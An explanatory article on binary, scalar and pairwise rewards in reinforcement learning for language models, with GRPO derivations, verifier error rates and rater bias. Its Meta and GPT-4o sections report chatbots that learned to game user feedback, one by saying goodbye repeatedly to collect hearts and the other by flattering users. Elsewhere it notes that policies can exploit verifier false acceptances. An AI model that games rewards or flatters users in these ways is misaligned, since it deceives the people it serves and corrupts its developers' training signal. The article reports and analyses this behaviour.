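# Binary, scalar and pairwise rewards for training language models, and how noise affects them

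## How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers do this after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. A pretrained model can continue almost any document but often doesn't answer questions, and reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to fix this.

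The effect can be large. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then on a reward built from human judgements. Their labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025) rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for keeping to a simple format, without training it on demonstrations first. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

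During training, the reward is the algorithm's only evidence about which responses are good, so the model improves only to the extent that good responses receive higher rewards than bad ones. The reward is usually based on one of three kinds of judgement: a yes or no (a binary reward), a number on a fixed scale (a scalar rating), or a choice between two responses (a pairwise preference). Each kind loses some information and adds its own errors. How much the errors matter depends on how the algorithm uses the reward.

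### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In each training step, the policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, for every prompt in a batch, and each rollout gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's advantage. It then changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next batch.

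Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which comes to about five million scored responses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of errors in the reward, uses a smaller setup of 120 prompts with 8 rollouts each. People could not grade responses that fast during training, so the scoring has to be automatic.

The score can come from a reward model, a rule-based verifier or a language-model judge. A reward model is a separate model that developers train on human or AI judgements to score responses. A rule-based verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs code against tests. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted with grading instructions.

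Many setups add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training. Ouyang and colleagues included one to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Removing it takes away one restraint on following a faulty reward. The penalty has since become somewhat less common. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that many setups for training reasoning switch it off entirely, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* has no effective penalty either.

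### From scores to an update

The quantity to maximise is the policy's average reward. For one prompt $x$,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for a possible response, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to $y$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of weights raises $J$ fastest. Nobody can add up a sum over every possible text, but there is a way round this. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient turns into an average over responses that the policy itself samples:

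$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}$ means the average over sampled responses, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely. Each sampled response therefore moves the weights towards producing it again, in proportion to its reward.

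If every reward is positive, this formula pushes up the probability of every sampled response, though it pushes bad ones up less. Over very many samples, the weakly pushed responses lose probability because the probabilities must sum to one. With only eight samples, the estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average estimate, because the subtracted term is on average $b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which equals $b$ times the gradient of 1, which is zero.

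Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the baseline from the group. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the group's rewards. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the first small step on a batch then follows

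$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change of weights and $y_i$ the text of rollout $i$. The full algorithm also stops pushing on a response once its probability has moved a set distance from where it stood when the batch began. GRPO usually applies one advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) in a response, so a single wrong line in a good answer gets the same credit as the rest.

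Suppose a judge gives each of eight responses to one prompt a score out of ten, and the scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. To make the effect visible, suppose also that the policy can write only these eight responses, that each starts with a probability of 12.5%, and that each has its own adjustable log-weight. The update then changes each log-weight in proportion to the response's advantage. The last column gives the probabilities after a step of one tenth of the advantage.

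| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12.4% |
| B | 9 | +4 | +2 | 15.2% |
| C | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 11.8% |
| D | 2 | −3 | −1.5 | 10.7% |
| E | 7 | +2 | +1 | 13.7% |
| F | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 11.8% |
| G | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12.4% |
| H | 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 11.8% |

The policy's average score rises from 5 to about 5.2. A and G get no push, but their probabilities fall slightly because B and E become more likely.

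In a real model, the same weights produce every response, so training that makes B more likely also makes other texts more likely if they resemble B in method, tone or layout, including texts that nobody has scored. This is how training generalises, and the effects of mistakes in the scores spread in the same way.

Adding 100 to all eight scores would change nothing in the advantage column, and neither would multiplying them all by ten. If the judge gave every response a 5, all the advantages would be zero and the prompt would teach the policy nothing. (*OR Else* (2026) notes the small constant that implementations add to the denominator so that this case doesn't end in a division by zero.)

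Dividing by the standard deviation is the more debatable part of the formula. As Lambert points out, it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division and uses the "score minus mean" column directly. This removes the extra weight on those prompts, but it also weakens the update from hard prompts where only one rollout in the group succeeds.

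A baseline shouldn't depend on the response it is used to evaluate, but the group mean includes that response's own score. Without the division, this is harmless because it changes only the step size. B is 4.57 above the average of the other seven responses and 4 above the group mean, which is exactly seven eighths as far. The same factor applies to every response in the group.

### Collected, output and used

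The phrase "trained on pairwise preferences" describes how the judgements were collected, but not what number the training algorithm received or how the algorithm used it. Much confusion about reward formats comes from failing to distinguish these three things. The collected format is the form of the original judgement, such as a tick, a mark out of five, or a choice between responses. The output format is what the reward model, verifier or judge returns for a response during training. The used quantity is the advantage, the relative number that multiplies the gradient.

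InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained, went through all three stages. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. They used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another depends on the difference between their scores. The trained reward model takes one response and returns one number, so the reinforcement learning stage could use 31,000 prompts without any human labels or comparisons.

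DeepSeek-R1 used feedback collected in several formats in a single training run. Guo and colleagues trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another DeepSeek model had compared, and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. For mathematics, a rule checked the final answer. Before updating the policy's weights, the training process turned this feedback into one number per response and compared it with the numbers for the other responses in the same group.

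| System | Collected | Output for one response | Used in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings, split into pairs | One score | Advantage over the return that a second network predicts |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | Comparisons of two responses | One score | Advantage over the group |
| DeepSeek-R1, safety | Safe or unsafe | One score | Advantage over the group |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | Reference answers | Correctness plus format | Advantage over the group |
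| Language-model judge with a rubric | Verdicts on separate criteria | Weighted total | Advantage over the group |

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) presents going from pairs to scores to advantages as the standard approach, then proposes a change to the last step. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Pairs of responses to the same prompt therefore can't determine where zero lies on the scale for that prompt. This doesn't affect the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to all the scores.

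Some systems continue to compare responses during training. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from a judge's comparisons among a prompt's responses. The obstacle is the number of comparisons, which *IRPM* (2026) puts at the order of $n^2$ for $n$ candidates if each is compared with every other. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons, and a group of sixteen needs 120. These systems still convert the comparisons into one reward per response, because the policy gradient requires a number for each response and can't use a pairwise comparison directly.

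A language-model judge can give rewards in more than one format. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes prompts for a judge to choose between a response and a reference answer, to score against a rubric, or to give a rating on a scale. A scalar reward can still be too coarse to separate similar responses. *RRC* describes judges whose score is the probability they give to a positive verdict. After one was trained to reason before answering, its probabilities were nearly all-or-nothing, so the reward was close to binary in practice and responses of similar quality were hard to tell apart.

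### True reward and two kinds of error

Designers want a model's responses to be correct, helpful and safe. The true reward is this quality, which they cannot measure directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, writes it as $r^*(x,y)$ and assumes that people's comparisons are noisy measurements of differences in it. Every reward that a policy trains on is a proxy for $r^*$ and can differ from it in two distinct ways.

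A random error does not depend on the response, given its true quality, and is drawn anew each time. For example, a parcel scale on a shaky counter sometimes reads a little high and sometimes a little low, whatever is in the parcel. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the response, so it recurs. A teacher who gives extra marks for neat handwriting will favour the same pupils next week, and a second teacher with the same preference will not correct the bias.

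Labels can contain both random errors and systematic biases. For example, a tired labeler may click on the wrong response, or a whole team of labelers may prefer long answers. The labelers hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the disagreement came from slips and how much from consistent differences in taste. We also can't use it to detect a bias that all the labelers shared, because that would show up as agreement.

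Guo and colleagues dealt with two kinds of bias when they collected comparisons for helpfulness. A language-model judge may favour whichever response comes first, so they had theirs compare each pair four times, with the positions assigned at random, and averaged the verdicts. This turns a systematic error into one much closer to random. The same method doesn't work for length bias, because a response has the same length in either position. For that, they balanced the data so that chosen and rejected responses were about equally long.

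Scores can carry both kinds too. A judge that samples its verdict may give the same essay a 6 and then a 7. A trained reward model normally returns the same score for the same text every time, so whatever error it makes on that text, it will make again. Some of those fixed errors began as random ones: with too few labels, a reward model can absorb a labeler's slip and repeat it as a quirk of its own. (How fast slips cancel as labels accumulate is a matter of arithmetic, for later.)

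Subtracting the group average removes one class of systematic error. If a judge adds two points to any answer about cooking, all eight responses to a cooking prompt and their mean rise by two, so the advantages don't change. Only error that differs between responses to the same prompt affects the weights. If the judge in the worked example had given C an 8 instead of a 4, C's advantage would have gone from −0.5 to about +1.15. B's would have fallen from 2 to 1.6, and those of A and G, whose scores were accurate, would have dropped below zero.

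That update is the same whether the four extra points came from a random error or a bias toward bullet points. On the next prompt, another random error would be as likely to affect a plain paragraph as a list, but the bias would again raise the scores of responses with bullet points.

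## Binary rewards: a yes or no for each response

A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. It is the standard reward for mathematics and code, where a rule-based verifier can check the response. In mathematics, the verifier has to extract the final answer and standardize its notation before comparing it with the reference answer. In code, each unit test supplies an input and checks the output, and a program usually has to pass every test to receive a 1.

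These verdicts can go straight into the advantage formula. If a share $q$ of the group passes, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which gives

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

Rollouts with the rarer verdict in a group get larger advantages in absolute value. When two rollouts out of eight pass, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58. When seven pass, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65.

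### Training on yes/no labels

No program can decide whether a reply to someone's bad day was kind. For qualities like this, developers collect yes/no labels and train a reward model to predict them. The model outputs a probability $s$ that the response would get a yes, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L=-\big[z\log s+(1-z)\log(1-s)\big]$$

where $z$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If the label is a yes, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Over many similar responses, the loss is smallest when $s$ equals the share of them that got a yes. If 30% of readers give a thumbs-up to a certain kind of answer, the best prediction for that kind of answer is 0.3. Yes/no labels can therefore produce a graded score.

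Each training example is one prompt, one response and one label, and the next example can come from a different conversation. This makes the labels easy to collect from a product's users. But a label may depend on the prompt or the user's mood as much as on the response.

An earlier method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains the policy on such labels without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired its loss function. KTO takes single responses marked good or bad and makes the good ones more probable, and the bad ones less probable, than they are under a reference copy of the model. It doesn't need a good and a bad response to the same prompt. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *RLBFF* (2025), the mark doesn't record why a response was judged good or bad, which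 could be correctness, helpfulness, coherence or some mixture.

### How little one verdict tells

If a response has probability $p$ of passing, the verdict carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$. At a pass rate of 99% it is only 0.08 bits, because nearly every verdict is the one that anybody would have guessed.

A threshold also hides differences between responses on the same side of it. A program that fails one test in fifty gets the same 0 as a program that doesn't run, and a correct guess gets the same 1 as a sound derivation. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that all-or-nothing supervision limits learning on tasks with partly correct answers, and they add a reward model's continuous scores to the verifier's verdicts.

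Some of the differences that a single binary reward hides show up in the average over many prompts. Sound derivations reach the right answer more often than guesses do, so they earn more reward on average. But a difference that never changes the verdict never affects the reward, however many rollouts the policy produces. For example, if the verifier reads only the final answer, an extra page of muddled working that leaves the answer unchanged does not lower the reward.

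### Groups without a gradient

Since equal rewards give zero advantages, a group is useful only if its verdicts differ. For a prompt on which each rollout passes with probability $p$, all $G$ verdicts are the same with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of passing | Information per verdict | Identical verdicts, group of 8 | Identical verdicts, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% | 0.003% |
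| 90% (or 10%) | 0.47 bits | 43% | 19% |
| 99% (or 1%) | 0.08 bits | 92% | 85% |

In a batch of 128 prompts that the policy solves 99% of the time, only about ten of the groups of eight responses would contribute to the update. The batch's average pass rate can hide this problem because $p$ is defined separately for each prompt. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, the average is 50%, which looks ideal, but the gradient is zero.

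One remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that the training method DAPO (Yu et al., 2025) does this. DAPO then samples more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the size of the useful batch steady, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes computing time. With groups of eight, the policy has to generate about 1.8 groups for each usable one at a 90% pass rate, and about 13 at 99%.

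Developers can also choose prompts of suitable difficulty before training. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on 5,000 problems that one model had solved at most a fifth of the time and another had solved one time in four. The chosen prompts become less suitable as the policy improves, because its success rate on prompts it once solved half the time rises towards 99%.

Wrong verdicts in either direction disrupt this process. Suppose all eight answers are right and the verifier rejects one. The group should have no effect on training, but it now passes the filter, and the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets +2.65. The entire training signal in these groups comes from the verifier's error, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it.

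Wrong rejections can also make a group that contains correct responses look entirely wrong. Early in one of their training runs, Xu and colleagues found that a rule-based verifier rejected every rollout for 50% of the prompts. Two language models rechecked the rejected answers and found no correct rollout for only 35%. The prompts that made up the difference were mostly hard problems that the policy had just begun to solve, where a reward would have been most useful.

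### How often real checkers are wrong

A checker has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that it rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it fails to reward. Youden's index, used in the section on averaging, combines the two. Many studies report precision and recall instead. Recall is one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of rewarded responses that are correct. It depends on the share of all responses that are correct, so it can't be converted into a false positive rate without that number.

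Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on a strong reasoning model's answers. On four mathematics datasets, at least 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of the correct answers. On a dataset of general science questions, they rejected between 42% and 65%. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was $\pi/4$. The verifiers also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models solve.

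Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 mathematics answers rejected by a rule-based verifier were correct. The verifier usually rejected them because of words in the answer, formatting, or notation such as an interval in place of an inequality. This figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected. If a policy is right 80% of the time, and the verifier rejects a tenth of its correct answers and all of its incorrect ones, then the verifier wrongly rejects 8 of every 100 responses and rightly rejects 20. Nearly 29% of the rejections are mistakes, although the false negative rate is only 10%.

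How often a verifier rejects correct answers depends largely on its configuration. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so any rejection had to be the verifier's mistake. Four verifier configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. These percentages don't carry over directly to training, because a policy doesn't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. But they show that two laboratories can report "accuracy" on the same problems and mean noticeably different things.

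Xin also found that one verifier accepted some wrong answers because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in ten thousand. For answers that were off by one, its false positive rate averaged 16% over all sizes, but the rate was 0% when the correct number was below 10,000 and 100% from 10,000 upwards.

Verifiers that are themselves language models often make more errors by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues (2025) that allow a direct comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also report an exception from El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in which a reward model for mathematics seldom accepted wrong answers but rejected a great many right ones.

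| Checker | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, on answers with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

Stronger models do better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.24% agreement with the correct verdicts on a benchmark of answers that are hard to compare. The same study trained policies with both kinds of verifier. The choice of verifier made little difference for numbers and simple expressions but a large difference for complex mathematical objects. An agreement score doesn't show how many of the errors are wrong acceptances and how many are wrong rejections, which matters because a policy can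 learn to trigger some wrong acceptances.

A hybrid applies the rules first and has the model check only the responses they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98% with most models. A policy they trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

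Unit tests err mainly by letting bugs through. Gupta and Joshi cite three studies that measured this in different ways:

- Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks, about 80-fold. Measured pass rates fell by up to 29%.
- Zhang (2026) found that the original tests of a similar set, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these were really wrong, so the longer suite made mistakes of its own.
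- Rajan (2026) searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This is the result of a deliberate attack, and says little about how often an ordinary attempt slips through.

The kind of error a checker makes depends on how it works. An answer matcher rejects correct answers written in a form that its programmer didn't anticipate. A test suite misses bugs that its author didn't think to test for, so it passes some faulty programs, and badly written tests can also reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests to catch the missed bugs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

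### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward and tested the result on the chatbot's users. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up.

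Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. At that rate, a single label carries about 0.01 bits of information, and a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". A missing heart is also weak evidence, since most satisfied users never leave one. Han and colleagues trained a classifier with cross-entropy loss on a million examples, in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%.

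Raising the share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every response. The classifier's output therefore overstates the true chance of a heart, but the order of the responses stays the same. Only the order mattered here, because in each training step the method sampled four responses and trained on the best one.

The classifier, P[Love], did well in checks before training. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot and the change in the rate of hearts when users had tried those versions. In a separate small test, a model trained on single labels came within 3% of the accuracy of one trained on pairs. But P[Love] was poor at separating factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals,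 which rarely get hearts.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of P[Love]. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward and 0.3 for a safety reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
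| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is relative. In absolute terms, the rate went from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts for every 100,000 messages. Such a rare signal is hard to measure as well as hard to learn from. Even with a million prompts on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version only just excluded zero.

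In Han and colleagues' results, the aggressive version lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both trained versions broke safety rules more often than the baseline did. These results are less favorable than their claim that the gain maintained helpfulness and safety.

Users tend to leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy therefore learned to say goodbye, as the "bye" row shows. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user had typed something unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

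P[Love] remained quite a good predictor of real hearts, since giving the score more weight did bring in more hearts. Hearts were a less reliable sign of a good reply. The 0.95 correlation could not have revealed this, because it compared the score only with hearts, and only for models not trained to earn them.

### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI had run into a similar problem a few months earlier. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

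OpenAI considered the signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and offered its explanation as an early assessment. The account is clearer about why the tests before release failed to stop the update. The evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for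 sycophancy and relied on the positive results. A trial that counts thumbs-up ratings can't reveal that a model has learned to earn them by flattery, because flattery raises the count.

### Yes/no questions about named principles

A heart or a thumbs-up doesn't show which quality of a response the user is judging. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia specify the quality in their method, Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF). The reward model reads a prompt, a response and a principle such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and predicts whether the response satisfies that principle.

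Wang and colleagues took their labels from comments that more than 7,000 people had written about pairs of responses. A language model extracted the principles behind each comment and gave each principle a supporting passage and a label of yes, no or partially. The researchers dropped the 13.8% of principles labelled "partially", because it was unclear how much "partially" meant. They also kept a principle only if all the annotators for a response had made comments about it that overlapped in meaning. This reduced the 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or about 33,000 after merging duplicates. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the extracted label in 88.9% of cases.

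The reward is $\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})$, which avoids groups in which every response gets the same reward. If the reward model gives three good responses a 97%, 98% and 99% chance of a yes, a binary reward would be 1 for each and the policy would learn nothing from them, whereas the log-odds are 3.5, 3.9 and 4.6. However, group normalisation scales these small gaps up to the same size as large ones. If the third response scores higher because of a quirk of wording, the policy will learn the quirk.

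The results below are from two benchmarks that test whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The baseline is a Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on preferences over the same kind of data.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry baseline | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes/no, trained only on "is it helpful?" | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Yes/no, many principles, one fixed for testing | 81.9% | 70.9% |
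| Yes/no, many principles, one chosen for each test category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the named principles, since the yes/no format with a single question was only slightly better than the baseline. Wang and colleagues also told the model in the last row which principle to apply in each category of the test, an advantage the baseline lacked. When the model used one principle throughout, its lead over the baseline on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.

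They then used the method to train Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley-Terry reward model raised it to 47.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label format either, because the yes/no model in this experiment reasoned at length before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model scored responses directly.

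## Scalar ratings: a score for each response

A scalar rating is a number that a person or a language model gives to one response on a fixed scale. People often use a five-point scale, and language-model judges often score from 0 to 100. Unlike a yes/no label, a rating can separate an adequate answer from an excellent one if the rater uses the numbers consistently.

Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Some still train on ratings by turning them into pairs, matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one. Others use a judge's score directly as the reward, or train a reward model to predict the ratings.

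Raters can also score several attributes of the same response. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a five-point scale. They could therefore record that an answer was correct but hard to follow. However, a rater's overall impression tends to influence the separate scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this effect in LLM judges scoring essays, as the correlation between a judge's sub-scores after accounting for essay quality. When the judges scored each attribute in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

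### Fitting a reward model to ratings

A regression reward model predicts the rating itself. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the finished response into one number per attribute. Training minimises the squared error

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert R_\phi(x_n,y_n)-\mathbf{m}_n\big\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathbf{m}_n$ for the ratings of response $y_n$ to prompt $x_n$, and $R_\phi(x_n,y_n)$ for the predicted ratings. The double bars mean that the gap on each attribute is squared and the squares are added up.

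Predicting the average rating minimizes squared error. If three people rate similar responses 5, 5 and 2, predicting 4 gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while predicting 5 gives 9. The model therefore learns the average rating for similar responses, and its output can fall between the points of the scale.

Training a reward model on more attributes doesn't always improve it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one 70-billion-parameter model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the helpfulness model got 93.0% and the five-attribute model got 92.4%.

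Rating several attributes may still make a reward harder to game, since a response has to do well on all of them. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network with two outputs, one fitted to pairwise preferences and one to attribute ratings. They then trained a policy on prompts unlike the reward model's training data and graded the results with a larger reward model. The grades rose more than with a reward model trained on pairs alone. Averaging the scores of a pairwise model and a separately trained attribute model was less reliable. The average did worse than the pairwise model alone at picking the best of many responses, apparently because attribute ratings were scarce and the attribute model was weak.

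The squared error also assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5, but raters may only mean that a 5 is better than a 4. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid this assumption. Their method takes one example from each rating class, sorts the examples by predicted reward, and penalises the reward model when an example's place in the order differs from its class. In tests with ratings from eight people, simulated robots learned faster with this method than with an earlier one that pushes all examples in a class towards the same score. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage carries over to language models.

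### Strict and lenient raters

The same number can mean different things coming from different raters. A simple way to write this is

$$m_{ij}=\beta_j+\lambda_j q_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of response $i$ and $q_i$ is the response's true quality. The offset $\beta_j$ is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. The stretch $\lambda_j$ is how many points the rater adds for one more unit of quality, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use a version with an offset but no stretch.

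Suppose that true quality runs from 0 to 10. A strict rater has an offset of −2 and a stretch of 1, and a lenient rater has an offset of 5 and a stretch of 0.5. Each rates a large pile of responses whose quality averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Response A is in the strict rater's pile and response B in the lenient rater's. Leaving out the noise, the ratings are:

| | Response A | Response B |
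|---|---|---|
| True quality | 7 | 6 |
| Rater | Strict | Lenient |
| Rating | 5 | 8 |
| Rater's average | 3 | 7.5 |
| Rater's standard deviation | 2 | 1 |
| Standardised rating | +1 | +0.5 |

A is the better response but gets the lower rating. Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation, restores the right order here.

Standardising works here only because the two piles were equally good. If the strict rater's pile had an average quality of 7, that rater's average would be 5, A's standardised rating would be 0, and B would come out ahead again. A low average can come from a strict rater or from poor responses, and we can tell which only if the raters score some of the same responses.

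Standardising doesn't remove noise either. If a rater's stretch is close to zero, most of the spread in their ratings is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that noise as large as everyone else's signal. Standardising also doesn't remove a rater's preference for bullet points, because that preference changes the order of the responses and not just the level of the scores.

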